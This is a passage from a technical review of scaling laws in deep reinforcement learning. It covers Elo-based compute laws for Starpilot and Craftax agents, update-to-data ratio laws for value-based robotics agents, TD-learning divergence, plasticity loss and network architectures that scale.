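To rate agents that never play each other, Zheng and colleagues ran them all on the same 1,024 reserved copies of the game. For each pair of agents, the one with the higher return on a copy wins, and a tie counts as half a win. They converted the resulting win rates into Elo ratings and set the rating of a randomly acting agent to zero. Only the order of the two returns counts, so an agent that beats another by one point on every copy gets the same win rate as one that beats it by fifty. This makes the ratings much less sensitive to an uneven point system.

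The best rating at each budget rose in a straight line against the logarithm of compute:

$$\text{Elo} = -3186 + 240.97\log_{10} C \ \text{(Starpilot)}$$

$$\text{Elo} = -1987 + 223.86\log_{10} C \ \text{(Craftax)}$$

An agent with ten times the compute of another should thus win about 80% of comparisons in Starpilot and 78% in Craftax. Fogelson and colleagues also use the strength measure for board games, in which the lines are power laws with exponents of 0.60 and 0.56. These are close to the exponent of 0.55 for Connect Four and Pentago, although Elo points from different games aren't directly comparable.

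In the lottery analogy for Hex, a player keeps the best of several independent attempts, and making ten times as many attempts gains 400 Elo. *When Agents Slow Down* stresses that this figure doesn't depend on how the scores are distributed. Ten times as much training gains less than 250 Elo in either game. But a player usually can't restart a game ten times and keep only the best result, so the comparison doesn't show that training is a poor use of resources.

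The law's hardest test was a run at $10^{19}$ FLOPs, 100 times the largest budget used to fit it. For Starpilot, the prediction is

$$-3186 + 240.97 \times 19 \approx 1{,}392$$

The agents reached 1,312 Elo, 80 points below the prediction. An agent at the predicted level would win 61% of comparisons with the actual one, whereas an exact prediction would give 50%. According to the scaling law, reaching 1,312 should have taken about $4.6 \times 10^{18}$ FLOPs, less than half of what the run used. Agents in Craftax fell short by almost the same amount, reaching 2,186 Elo against a prediction of 2,267.

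| Budget (FLOPs) | Starpilot, predicted | Starpilot, achieved | Craftax, predicted | Craftax, achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{18}$ | 1,152 | 1,111 | 2,043 | 2,088 |
| $10^{19}$ | 1,392 | 1,312 | 2,267 | 2,186 |

The achieved ratings at $10^{18}$ are the best over all the sizes tried, while the run at $10^{19}$ used only the predicted size. If we compare only the predicted sizes at both budgets, the last tenfold increase in compute gained 210 Elo in Starpilot and 123 in Craftax. The Craftax gain is little more than half of what the fitted slope implies. Either the curve is starting to flatten or the extrapolated training settings were no longer the best ones. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it tested only one configuration at the largest budget. Zheng and colleagues call the extrapolation reliable over two orders of magnitude. That is a fair description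 for planning a run, but a generous one for forecasting the gains from more compute in Craftax.

The Craftax run still scored 54.0% on the benchmark, compared with 20.6% for the best previously published agent. It used 135 billion frames, while the earlier agent used 4 billion, because the researchers were optimizing for compute efficiency rather than sample efficiency.

### Can return be extrapolated after all?

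When Zheng and colleagues fitted average return with the same kind of straight line, the line fitted poorly in both games. In Starpilot, its predictions for the larger budgets were much further off than the Elo line's. Elo was the better measure for this kind of formula, but a straight line is a poor choice for a return that rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again.

*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) uses a more flexible formula that joins several power laws with smooth bends. When fitted to part of Hilton and colleagues' Starpilot frontier, the formula closely predicted the rest, so return in Starpilot is not inherently unpredictable. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to several variables at once and also reports accurate extrapolation for reinforcement learning.

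The flexible formula needs more data, though. With one bend, it has six adjustable constants to the Elo line's two, and Zheng and colleagues had only five budgets to fit. The formula also needs data close to the bend or beyond it. In an experiment on four-digit addition, the curve bent at about 415 training examples, and *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* reports accurate predictions only when the fit included runs with at least 720. A developer whose small runs all lie well before a bend can't use this formula to predict it.

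*Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games* (Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues, 2023) trained actor-critic agents of many sizes on NetHack and found that game score varied smoothly with compute. As the compute budget grew, the best agents used both larger networks and more experience. This evidence is preliminary, since each configuration was run only once. The paper's main experiments trained agents to copy an expert program instead of learning from rewards. In every game tested, a lower cross-entropy loss in predicting the expert's moves went with a higher score, so the loss was a good guide to return, but agents that learn from rewards have no such loss to track.

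### A smaller network overtakes a larger one in Craftax

Between $3 \times 10^{13}$ and $10^{15}$ FLOPs, Craftax is an exception to the rule that the best network size grows with the compute budget. Of the two network sizes Zheng and colleagues compared, the larger did better at $10^{14}$ FLOPs, the smaller at $3 \times 10^{14}$, and the larger again at $10^{15}$.

The paper attributes the reversal to a rule of the game. On most floors, the agent must defeat eight enemies to open the way down. On the first floor, the dungeon entrance is always open, so the agent can skip the fighting, but it lies inside a mountain and is hard to reach. Fighting is easier to learn, and the agents learned it first. Up to $10^{14}$ FLOPs, agents of all sizes rarely entered the dungeon. At $3 \times 10^{14}$ FLOPs, they had learned to enter it and had largely stopped fighting, even though fighting still earned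 points.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that this exchange favours the smaller network. An agent needs more capacity to add a skill, but it can reuse existing capacity when it swaps one skill for another. A larger network then has little advantage, and the smaller network trains on more frames for the same compute. *SCALAR* (2026) reports that most standard agents enter the dungeon in 80 to 95% of runs, so the exchange happens early in learning the game.

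The success rates for fighting and entering the dungeon changed at the budgets this explanation implies, which supports it. But the researchers call it a conjecture. They didn't change the rule or the rewards to see whether the reversal would disappear, or rule out other causes, such as a larger network losing its ability to learn during training.

### Ray interference

Zheng and colleagues compare the exchange of skills to ray interference, a problem that Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) described in *Ray Interference* in agents that learn from their own behaviour. It requires both that skills compete within a shared network, so that improving one can damage another, and that the agent learns more about what it already does well.

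Their smallest example has two signals and two actions. The agent sees one signal at a time and earns a reward for choosing the matching action. Let $J_1$ and $J_2$ be the probabilities that it responds correctly to the first and second signals. Its network has separate weights for each signal, plus one shared parameter that makes the first action more likely for both. Increasing that parameter helps with the first signal and hurts with the second. Learning from its own choices, the agent improves on the first signal at the rate

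$$\dot J_1 = 2u_1^2 - u_1u_2, \qquad u_i = J_i(1-J_i)$$

and the rate for the second has the same form with the numbers exchanged.

If the agent starts at $J_1 = 0.1$ and $J_2 = 0.5$, $J_2$ rises at a rate of 0.10 while $J_1$ falls at 0.006, so the stronger skill suppresses the weaker one. $J_1$ starts to recover only after $J_2$ has passed 0.8. When $J_2$ reaches 0.9, $J_1$ is back at about 0.10, and their sum rises at only 0.017, less than a fifth of its initial rate. The average return plateaus because the agent has little left to learn about the second signal and rarely tries the right action for the first, so it rarely gets a reward to learn from. Very flat plateaus are more likely when the skills start more unequal. In tests that started from low performance, a fifth of the runs slowed to a rate of 0.00001 or less.

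Supervised learning removes this plateau, even with the same network and competition for the shared parameter. If the learner received the correct answer each time, $J_1$ would initially rise at 0.117 and $J_2$ at 0.025, so the weaker skill would improve faster. The plateaus also disappeared when Schaul and colleagues gave each skill its own network or let the agent gather data by acting at random.

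The problem gets worse with more skills. In tests with up to eight signals, all competing with one another, the agents often learned the last few one at a time, and each plateau took exponentially longer to escape than the one before. Learning time can thus grow exponentially with the number of competing skills, another measure of problem size, even if each skill is simple and the horizon is a single step. Schaul and colleagues add that many deep agents show no visible plateaus, perhaps because learning one skill often helps with another.

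The Craftax agents fit this picture only in part. One source of reward did crowd out another, but the agents had learned fighting first, and they dropped it because the new route made it unnecessary. *Ray Interference* doesn't study how the best network size depends on compute. The idea that competition between skills favors smaller networks comes from Zheng and colleagues. They could test it with the controls that Schaul and colleagues recommend, such as a separate network for each skill or a fixed set of training data.

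### No single law for every environment

Zheng and colleagues conclude that a single scaling law need not hold for every environment, because the results depend on how the rules and rewards interact with learning. This general claim is well supported, since random exploration in Deep Sea does not follow any power law, and the designers of Craftax changed which skills agents learned just by changing the points.

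The evidence for different exponents in different video games is weaker. Zheng and colleagues found exponents for network size of 0.44 in Starpilot and 0.43 in Craftax, despite different inputs, networks and rules. For Starpilot alone, Hilton and colleagues found values from 0.50 to 0.65, depending on the difficulty mode and on whether they varied width or depth. The measured exponent therefore varies more between studies and methods in Starpilot than between the two games in Zheng and colleagues' study. Part of the difference between the studies may come from Zheng and colleagues' use of a separate run for each budget, but they also used a different algorithm. Their results make a common exponent plausible, but two games and one algorithm are too few to establish it.

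Local breaks hinder forecasting more than differences between games do. Zheng and colleagues left the $10^{14}$ budget out of their Craftax fits for the training settings because of the reversal, and their law for network size starts at $10^{15}$, where the larger network was ahead again. They could do this because the reversal happened at budgets small enough to explore thoroughly. Deeper floors require the agent to fight again and to learn new skills, so another reversal could occur at a budget too large to explore thoroughly, and a line fitted to the smaller runs would not reveal it.

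## Scaling laws for value-based agents in simulated robotics

The A2C agents that Zheng and colleagues trained on video games discard each batch of experience after learning from it, so they have to play more to train more. That is practical in a fast game, but robots gather experience in slow physics simulations or in real time. Value-based agents for robotics therefore store their experience and learn from it repeatedly. This lets developers choose how much computation to spend on each piece of data, a choice that Chinchilla-type laws don't cover. Two teams with some members in common fitted scaling laws for this choice.

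### Learning repeatedly from stored experience

After every step, the agent adds a record to a replay buffer: the state $s$, the action $a$, the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$. To train, it draws a random batch of records and adjusts a Q-network, which estimates the return $Q(s,a)$ from taking action $a$ in state $s$. For each record, the TD error is

$$r + \gamma\,\bar{Q}(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

and each update reduces the average squared error over the batch. Here $\bar{Q}$ is the target network, a copy of the Q-network that follows the original slowly so that the targets don't jump after every update. The action $a'$ is one that the current policy would choose in $s'$, whatever the agent actually did at the time. Records from older, worse policies therefore remain useful, and researchers call this off-policy learning.

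A robot's actions are continuous motor commands, so the agent can't compare the values of all of them. Instead, it trains an actor to propose high-value actions. These agents are therefore actor-critic methods in the broad sense, but both teams call them value-based because the learning depends on the Q-network.

The updates-to-data (UTD) ratio, $\sigma$, is the number of updates per environment step. With batches of $B$ records, the agent draws each record about $\sigma B$ times on average over a run.

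### Trading data for compute

Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, studied three algorithms on 12 tasks. They trained SAC on four tasks from OpenAI Gym, BRO (a larger, more heavily regularised relative of SAC) on seven from the DeepMind Control Suite, and PQL, which is built for massively parallel simulation, on one from Isaac Gym. In most tasks a simulated body has to stand, walk or run. The researchers measured the number of environment steps, $D$, that an agent needed to reach a chosen return, and fitted

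$$D(\sigma) = D_{\min} + \left(\frac{\beta}{\sigma}\right)^{\alpha}$$

$D_{\min}$ is the amount of data an agent would need even with unlimited updates. For the DeepMind tasks, the fit is $D = D_{\min}\left(1 + (\sigma/0.45)^{-0.74}\right)$, so doubling the update-to-data ratio $\sigma$ cuts the data needed beyond $D_{\min}$ by 40%.

Compute follows from the data. For a network with $N$ parameters, each record in a batch takes three forward passes of $2N$ operations and one backward pass of $4N$, which gives $C = 10\,N B \sigma D$. The best batch size also falls as the UTD ratio rises, roughly as $\sigma^{-0.47}$ in these tasks. Substituting both relations gives a sum of two power laws:

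$$C \propto \sigma^{0.53} + 0.55\,\sigma^{-0.21}$$

The rising term dominates over the range tested, so extra updates reduce the data needed but increase the compute. Below a ratio of about 0.13, the falling term would dominate, and making fewer updates would increase both.

The table applies the fitted rules to one task, in which a two-legged simulated cheetah learns to run, using a network with 4.92 million parameters. Rybkin and colleagues combine compute $C$ and environment steps $D$ into a budget $F = C + \delta D$, where $\delta$ is the number of FLOPs that one environment step counts for. They set $\delta$ to $10^{10}$ for these tasks so that the budget approximates elapsed time. The last column uses a $\delta$ ten times higher.

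| UTD ratio | Batch size | Learning rate | Steps needed | Compute (FLOPs) | Budget at $\delta = 10^{10}$ | Budget at $\delta = 10^{11}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 784 | 0.00075 | 674,000 | $1.30 \times 10^{16}$ | $1.97 \times 10^{16}$ | $8.04 \times 10^{16}$ |
| 1 | 560 | 0.00063 | 544,000 | $1.50 \times 10^{16}$ | $2.04 \times 10^{16}$ | $6.94 \times 10^{16}$ |
| 2 | 400 | 0.00052 | 466,000 | $1.83 \times 10^{16}$ | $2.30 \times 10^{16}$ | $6.50 \times 10^{16}$ |
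| 4 | 288 | 0.00044 | 419,000 | $2.38 \times 10^{16}$ | $2.80 \times 10^{16}$ | $6.57 \times 10^{16}$ |
| 8 | 208 | 0.00037 | 392,000 | $3.21 \times 10^{16}$ | $3.60 \times 10^{16}$ | $7.12 \times 10^{16}$ |

Increasing updates from one per step to eight saves 28% of the data and multiplies compute by 2.1. At the lower price of data, the cheapest setting in the table is one update every two steps, and at the higher price it is two updates per step. In the OpenAI Gym tasks, going from one update per step to eight saves 55% of the data and multiplies compute by only 1.8.

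These compute figures leave out the actor. Rybkin and colleagues update it once per environment step, and they estimate that an actor as large as the critic needs $12N$ operations per record. Including it would more than double the compute at a UTD ratio of 1 but add only 15% at a ratio of 8. Training with eight updates per step would then take 12% more compute than training with one. The data law would not change, but the shape of the frontier between data and compute depends heavily on which operations are counted.

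### Smaller batches and lower learning rates

To find the best settings, Rybkin and colleagues swept batch sizes and learning rates at several UTD ratios and fitted a power law to each. The learning rate fell as $\sigma^{-0.26}$ in the DeepMind tasks and $\sigma^{-0.30}$ in OpenAI Gym, and the batch size fell as $\sigma^{-0.47}$ and $\sigma^{-0.33}$. (For Isaac Gym, the paper prints a learning-rate formula that gives values above 8, although the rates tested were at most 0.0003, so the formula is probably misprinted or in other units.)

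The batch rule is meant to limit overfitting to old data. In the cheetah task, keeping the batch at 560 while raising the UTD ratio from 1 to 8 would increase the average number of times each record is drawn from 560 to 4,480. The smaller batch set by the rule holds that average to about 1,700. In the experiments, a higher ratio widened the gap between the TD error on the whole buffer and the error on the 16 newest records, and smaller batches narrowed it. The learning-rate rule is meant to limit plasticity loss, in which a network gradually loses its ability to fit new targets.

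The batch rule is the opposite of the one for A2C, where the best batch size grew with compute. The two don't conflict because A2C's batches contain fresh experience, so a larger batch doesn't mean more repetition. Rybkin and colleagues also found almost no correlation between the best batch size and the best learning rate, whereas in supervised learning the two usually have to change together.

They tested the rules by extrapolation. In OpenAI Gym, they fitted the settings at UTD ratios of 1 to 8 and applied them at 0.5 and 16, where the fitted settings did better than settings tuned at one ratio and kept for all. They also left out two UTD ratios when fitting the data law, and the two largest budgets when fitting the best ratio for a budget. They describe these forecasts as reliable but show them only in plots, without reporting a numerical error. The tests of the UTD ratio reach at most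 a factor of four beyond the fitted range, compared with a factor of 100 in compute for the A2C laws.

### Adding network size

Rybkin and colleagues kept the network size fixed for each algorithm. Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, varied it too, with networks 256 to 4,096 units wide, batches of 4 to 4,096 records and UTD ratios mainly from 1 to 8. They ran full grids on four humanoid tasks, mostly with BRO, and fitted

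$$D(\sigma,N) = D_{\min} + \left(\frac{a}{\sigma}\right)^{\alpha} + \left(\frac{b}{N}\right)^{\beta}$$

This has the shape of the Chinchilla law, with the data requirement in place of the loss and the UTD ratio in place of the number of tokens. The best allocation follows by the same steps. If compute is proportional to $\sigma N D$, the cheapest way to reach the target with a given amount of data satisfies $\alpha(a/\sigma)^{\alpha} = \beta(b/N)^{\beta}$, so the best network size grows as $\sigma^{\alpha/\beta}$. That exponent is 1.13 for an average of seven medium-difficulty DeepMind tasks and 0.61 for an average of six hard ones. A tenfold increase in the UTD ratio thus goes with a network 14 times larger in one group and 4 times larger in the other. (This version of compute ignores batch size, on the grounds that a batch can run in parallel. It measures elapsed time better than it measures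 operations.)

The exponents fitted to single tasks can differ widely even when the formulas predict similar reductions in data, because the floor and the exponents compensate for each other. For the UTD ratio, the exponent is 0.15 when a humanoid learns to crawl and 2.53 when it learns to stand. Yet starting from a network of 2 million parameters and one update per step, the formulas imply that eight times as many updates would reduce the data needed by 14% for crawling and 16% for standing. A network eight times larger would reduce it by 32% and 34%, respectively.

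The floor is equally hard to interpret. Both teams fitted BRO on the DeepMind task of making a humanoid stand. For a network of 4.92 million parameters, the two formulas agree fairly well within the tested range. They give 590,000 and 700,000 steps at a ratio of 1, and both give about 430,000 at a ratio of 8. But the floor is 380,000 steps in Rybkin and colleagues' fit and 15,000 in Fu and colleagues'. The target returns may have differed somewhat, but a 25-fold gap suggests that neither number measures the task's intrinsic difficulty.

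To test the joint law, Fu and colleagues fitted it on widths up to 2,048 and ratios up to 8. Its average error was 10.0% on the fitted settings, 14.9% on settings they called interpolated and 18.0% on extrapolated settings, which doubled the largest width, the largest ratio or both. The interpolated settings included a ratio of 12, which is above the fitted range, so they also involved some extrapolation.

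An 18% error is small enough for estimating how much simulation is needed, but large compared with the benefit of choosing the right allocation of compute. Using extra compute only for updates required 26% more data on average than the recommended mix, and using it only for a larger network required 11% more. The formula also can't represent a larger network doing worse, which happened in the DeepMind standing task, where a width of 2,048 performed worse than 1,024 at low UTD ratios.

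### Why large batches harm small networks

Fu and colleagues found that larger batches reduced the TD error on the training data. They also measured the error on validation data, which came from a second copy of the environment and was never used for training. In the crawling task, larger batches stopped reducing this validation error or increased it for networks 256 and 512 units wide. Wider networks could use much larger batches before this happened.

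Fu and colleagues call this TD-overfitting. Unlike ordinary overfitting, which affects networks large enough to memorise noise in their training data, it affected small networks most. They propose that a small network has to use the same internal features for many different situations, so when it fits the targets in one batch closely, its estimates for other situations change too. Those estimates soon enter the target network and become part of the next targets, which spreads the error. A small batch makes each step noisier and keeps the network from fitting bad targets too closely.

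To test whether the targets were the cause, the researchers trained a second network, the passive critic, alongside the main one. It learned to match the main network's targets but did not affect those targets or the agent's behaviour. With targets from a main network 512 units wide, a passive critic of width 2,048 had only slightly lower validation error than a small one, which suggests that limited capacity was not the small network's only problem. With targets from a main network of width 2,048, even passive critics of width 512 or 1,024 did well.

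This is good evidence that the problem lies in the data or targets, not in the network being fitted to them. It doesn't fully isolate the effect of the targets, because the main network also trains the actor, which collects the data. A small main network may have produced data that was harder to learn from as well as worse targets.

The resulting rule for batch size is

$$B(\sigma,N) = \frac{a_B}{\sigma^{\alpha_B}\left(1 + b_B N^{-\beta_B}\right)}$$

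with separate positive constants for each task. For crawling at one update per step, it gives a batch of about 270 for 2 million parameters, 1,110 for 16 million and at most 1,680 for any size. The rule's average error is 48.9%, hardly better than the 55.1% of a plain power law, and the fitted exponent for network size ranges from 0.07 to 12.71 across four tasks. Only the direction of the effect is well established. Precision matters little here, since a batch two to four times too large required only 18% more data. The learning rate mattered even less: the usual 0.0003 was close to the best at every network size and UTD ratio.

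### What the laws can forecast

Both teams start with a return that their small runs have already reached and predict the resources needed to reach it under other settings, not the return that a larger run would achieve. The fitted constants apply to only one target return, and Fu and colleagues refitted them for 20 different returns in each task. Zheng and colleagues therefore classify that study as being about allocation and hyperparameters, not performance.

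To go beyond the returns already reached, both teams extrapolate in the budget $F$, assuming that a larger budget always gives a higher return. They use this to recommend how to divide the budget, but the best choices are only partly predictable. Rybkin and colleagues report that the best UTD ratio falls as $F^{-0.53}$, so a budget ten times larger lowers it to about 30% of its earlier value. Fu and colleagues found that the best ratio and network size for a given budget were unpredictable, even after at least 50 runs per setting in the crawling task. The total data and compute were much more predictable, because many combinations of ratio and size require nearly the same budget.

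The highest target return in each task was one that 80% of the combinations of network size and UTD ratio could reach. This target was low in the hardest tasks, at 190 points out of 1,000 for a running humanoid and 270 for a running dog, so the laws for those tasks describe the early part of learning.

Each new task requires new experiments, because the amount of data needed differs widely between tasks. Within the DeepMind suite, Rybkin and colleagues' floor varies 16-fold, from 24,000 steps for swinging up a pole on a cart to 380,000 for the standing humanoid. Neither team varied problem size systematically, and the number of joints is a poor substitute for it. In OpenAI Gym, the four-legged Ant has 8 motorized joints and the Humanoid has 17, yet the Ant needs 1.5 times as much data.

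### Averaging, dense rewards and later tests

Some of the regularity comes from how the researchers processed the data. They replaced each learning curve with the closest curve that never falls, so an agent that reached the target and then got worse still counts as having reached it. Rybkin and colleagues also fitted one exponent to all the tasks in a suite and let only the coefficients differ. Because separate fits were sometimes unstable, Fu and colleagues did the same for 13 DeepMind tasks, using older runs with a constant batch size. A shared exponent reduces noise, but a developer working on one robot needs the curve for that robot.

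These tasks are favourable because most reward the agent at every step for something like speed or posture. The agent can therefore learn which direction is better from even clumsy movements, and mild random exploration is enough. In Deep Sea, by contrast, an agent with no successes in its buffer can't learn about the goal, however often it trains on that data. Abraham, Shi and Finn (2026), in *Long-Horizon Q-Learning*, tested a humanoid in a giant maze that takes thousands of steps and gives a reward only at the exit. Standard TD learning solved none of the five versions, even with previously recorded data, so a scaling law would have no finite data requirement to fit.

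Abraham and colleagues recently reproduced the finding that larger TD batches stop improving performance or reduce it. *An Augmented Lagrangian Approach to Lifted Bellman Linear Programming* (2026) also reports that two TD-based methods scored zero on two long mazes when the batch size rose to 4,096 and nothing else changed. Neither experiment tested whether a larger network would have tolerated the larger batch.

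Park (2026), in *Scalable Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Batch Scaling*, varied both network size and batch size, using ten Atari games and PQN, a Q-learning method without a replay buffer. Park concludes that a large fixed batch lowers performance at every network size, which would contradict Fu and colleagues. The scores are more mixed. Doubling the batch to 8,192 improved the smallest network in eight games, while quadrupling it to 16,384 made the middle-sized network worse in seven games and the largest worse in six, with three runs per setting. Larger networks therefore did not clearly prevent the harm from large batches, but a larger batch in this method also means fewer updates per step, so the experiment changed batch size and update frequency together. Starting with small batches and enlarging them as the policy settled beat both fixed sizes in eight of ten games for each of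 the two larger networks. The best batch size may therefore depend on the stage of training, which neither team's formula includes.

The benefit of more updates also varies by algorithm. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared MR.Q and Newt on five collections of tasks. MR.Q gained consistently from a higher UTD ratio, while Newt gained less and was more sensitive to the ratio. The benefit of larger networks likewise depends on their design. In *Module-Specific Training Strategies for Effective Network Scaling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), large critics did best on two of the hard DeepMind tasks only when a modern architecture was combined with a suitable training regime.

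An algorithm that scales predictably may still perform worse than another on a given task. Peschl, Kianfar and Dijkman (2026), in *QTOP*, trained a simulated humanoid to copy recorded human movements, giving each method 200 GPU-hours. On unseen movements, the average position error was 46 mm for standard PPO, 55 mm for SAC and 69 mm for FastTD3, another value-based method, even after an automated agent had tuned FastTD3 using up to 100 training runs. SAC also stopped improving well before PPO did. Each figure averages only two runs, but the gaps between methods are far larger than the reported uncertainties.

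## Why larger networks do not always help in reinforcement learning

The scaling laws for simulated robotics describe networks designed to scale. With plainer networks, adding parameters can lower the return. In *SimBa*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024) trained SAC on three humanoid tasks with networks of 0.1 to 17 million parameters. The return fell as a plain network grew, but rose with size when they changed the network's internal structure and kept the same algorithm. Larger plain networks can do worse partly because of how TD learning forms its targets.

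### How TD learning can diverge

TD learning bootstraps, meaning that its targets contain the learner's own estimates. Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, illustrate the danger with an older two-state example. State 1 leads to state 2, which leads back to itself until the episode ends. Every reward is zero, so both true values are zero. The learner has a single weight $w$ and estimates $V(1) = w$ and $V(2) = 2w$, so setting $w = 0$ would make both estimates correct.

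Suppose that $w = 1$, the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the learning rate is 0.1. The target for state 1 is $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$, which is 0.8 above the current estimate, so the update raises $w$ to 1.08. But this also raises $V(2)$, and the target moves further away. Each update of state 1 has the same effect:

$$w \leftarrow w + 0.1\,(2\gamma - 1)\,w = 1.08\,w$$

After 100 such updates, $w$ is about 2,200. The same thing happens for any discount factor above one half.

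Updating state 2 shrinks $w$. Its target is $1.8w$ and its estimate is $2w$, so each update multiplies $w$ by 0.96, or by less if we account for the end of the episode. Two updates of state 2 outweigh one of state 1. An agent that learns from its own current behaviour visits state 2 many times per episode and state 1 only once, so $w$ shrinks to zero. If the agent instead draws the two states equally often from stored data, each pair of updates multiplies $w$ by 1.037, and the estimates grow without limit.

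Researchers call the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data the deadly triad. Without bootstrapping, the target for state 1 would be the actual return of zero, and $w$ would shrink. If a table replaced the shared weight, updating only state 1 would bring $V(1)$ to 1.8 and leave it there, which is wrong but finite. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, says the divergence occurs because bootstrapping methods typically don't minimise any fixed objective. Each step here changes the error surface, whereas a supervised learner with a small enough learning rate moves downhill on a fixed one.

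### Divergence in deep agents

Van Hasselt and colleagues then looked for the same behaviour in DQN agents on 57 Atari games. They ran each of 336 combinations of settings three times per game. With clipped rewards and a discount factor of 0.99, no true value could exceed 100, so they counted any larger estimate as "soft divergence". Estimates often passed a million, but they usually came back down, and none grew without limit. In a modified version of the two-state example with a second adjustable parameter, the estimates also grow at first and then settle at the correct values.

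Bootstrapping less often made basic Q-learning more stable. Soft divergence occurred in 94% of runs when the target used one real reward before the network's own estimate, and in 21% when it used ten. The researchers also expected larger networks to be more stable, because a flexible network can behave more like a table. They found the opposite for basic Q-learning, with soft divergence in 53% of runs for small networks and 67% for larger ones. Despite this instability, the best-scoring agents used the larger networks. A more careful form of Q-learning kept soft divergence at about 10% for every network size.

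Modern robotics tasks can produce much worse failures. Nauman, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2024), in *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic*, the paper that introduced BRO, trained more than 15,000 agents to find out which design choices let the critic grow. On simulated dogs, among the hardest DeepMind tasks, they compared three networks within the same algorithm:

| Critic network | Final return (maximum 1,000) | Average value estimate | TD error | Gradient size |
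|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRO's network | 764 | 58 | 0.38 | 36 |
| Spectral normalisation (an earlier remedy) | 74 | 154 | 43,000 | 88 |
| Plain | 167 | 120,000 | 60 million | 96,000 |

The plain network's average value estimate was more than 100 times the highest possible return. These agents used the same algorithm apart from the network, so the difference comes from the network.

### Plasticity loss and dormant neurons

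Plasticity loss can stop an agent from improving even if its estimates don't diverge. A direct way to measure it is to give a trained network new targets and compare how well it fits them with how well a newly initialized copy does.

One visible symptom is neurons that hardly respond to any input. *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives each neuron a score, its average activation divided by the average for its layer:

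$$s_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,|h_i(x)|}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}\,|h_k(x)|}$$

Here $h_i(x)$ is the output of neuron $i$ for input $x$, and $H$ is the number of neurons in the layer. A neuron is dormant if its score is at or below a threshold $\tau$. If four neurons have average activations of 2.4, 1.2, 0.38 and 0.02, the layer's average is 1, and only the last neuron is dormant at a threshold of 0.025. In DQN agents on Atari games, the share of dormant neurons rose steadily during training, so the network used less and less of its nominal size.

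Larger networks and larger problems can make dormancy worse. According to *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026), Sokar and Castro found in 2025 that the layer with the most inputs had the most dormant neurons, and that averaging the image features before that layer reduced the number. *PRIME* (2026) cites a similar result for QMIX, a method for training teams of agents, where the share of dormant neurons grew with team size.

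*SingularClip* (2026) lists two causes of plasticity loss besides dormancy. Gradients from earlier learning may conflict with what the agent needs now, as competing skills do in ray interference. The effective learning rate may also fall. In a normalised layer, doubling all the weights leaves the output unchanged but halves the gradient, so the same nominal learning rate has less effect as the weights grow during training.

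Extra updates on the same data can make the problem appear sooner. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the SimBa network's performance stopped improving beyond two updates per step on hard DeepMind tasks and beyond one on hard HumanoidBench tasks. Resetting its weights every 500,000 updates restored the improvement. Since a reset adds no data or parameters, this suggests that the network had lost the ability to benefit from the extra updates. In the original *SimBa* experiments, also on hard DeepMind tasks, performance improved steadily up to 16 updates per step without resets, so the limit probably depends on details of the training setup.

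Researchers still disagree about what to measure. In multi-agent learning, *Stagnant Neuron* (2026) reports that repair methods work better when they target "stagnant" neurons instead of dormant ones. *PRIME* notes that PPO also loses plasticity and that several remedies developed for off-policy agents do not help it. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) argues that most remedies do not explain why plasticity loss occurs. The share of dormant neurons is a useful warning sign, but no formula yet predicts return from it.

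### Networks that keep improving with size

The most successful remedies use components already standard in language models. Layer normalisation rescales the activations in a layer to a standard mean and spread. A residual block computes $x + f(x)$ instead of $f(x)$, which gives signals and gradients a direct path through the network. BRO combines both with periodic resets and weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights.

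With this design, Nauman and colleagues varied the critic from 0.55 to 26 million parameters. Performance rose strongly up to about 5 million parameters and then levelled off. A critic with 26 million parameters and one update per step performed much better than a small one with 15 updates per step and took a third of the time. The network performed weakly in standard SAC without BRO's other changes. Enlarging the actor didn't improve performance and sometimes reduced it.

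SimBa also standardises each input by its running mean and variance. On hard DeepMind tasks, adding residual connections to a large plain network raised the return by 50 points out of 1,000. Adding layer normalisation alone raised it by 150, and adding all the components together raised it by 550. The components evidently depend on one another, because the separate gains add up to much less than the combined gain.

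Lee, Hwang and colleagues attribute the gains to a bias toward simple functions. They measured how rapidly an untrained network's output varies with its input, and found that architectures with smoother outputs scaled better. This is a correlation across a few designs, and the same components also stabilise gradients, which could explain the gains instead. *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Creus Castanyer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) attributes poor scaling to the combination of changing data and gradient problems caused by poor architectures. It reports that simple changes to stabilise gradients gave strong performance across a range of depths and widths.

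SimbaV2, which Lee, Lee and colleagues introduced, goes further by rescaling the weight vectors to length 1 after every update. This keeps the effective learning rate steady, whereas in SimBa it rose in the early layers and fell in the output layers. As the critic grew from 0.3 to 17.8 million parameters, SimbaV2 kept improving on hard HumanoidBench tasks, while SimBa levelled off. Both improved on hard DeepMind tasks.

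Across 57 tasks, SimbaV2 scored 0.892 with two updates per step, compared with 0.780 for SimBa. Scores are normalised differently in each collection, and 1 is not a ceiling. About three quarters of the improvement over SimBa comes from 19 tasks in MuJoCo and HumanoidBench, while the 28 DeepMind tasks contribute little. SimbaV2 prevents the decline that more computation can cause, but raising the number of updates per step from two to eight increased its score by only 2%, to 0.911.

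### Classification losses and mixtures of experts

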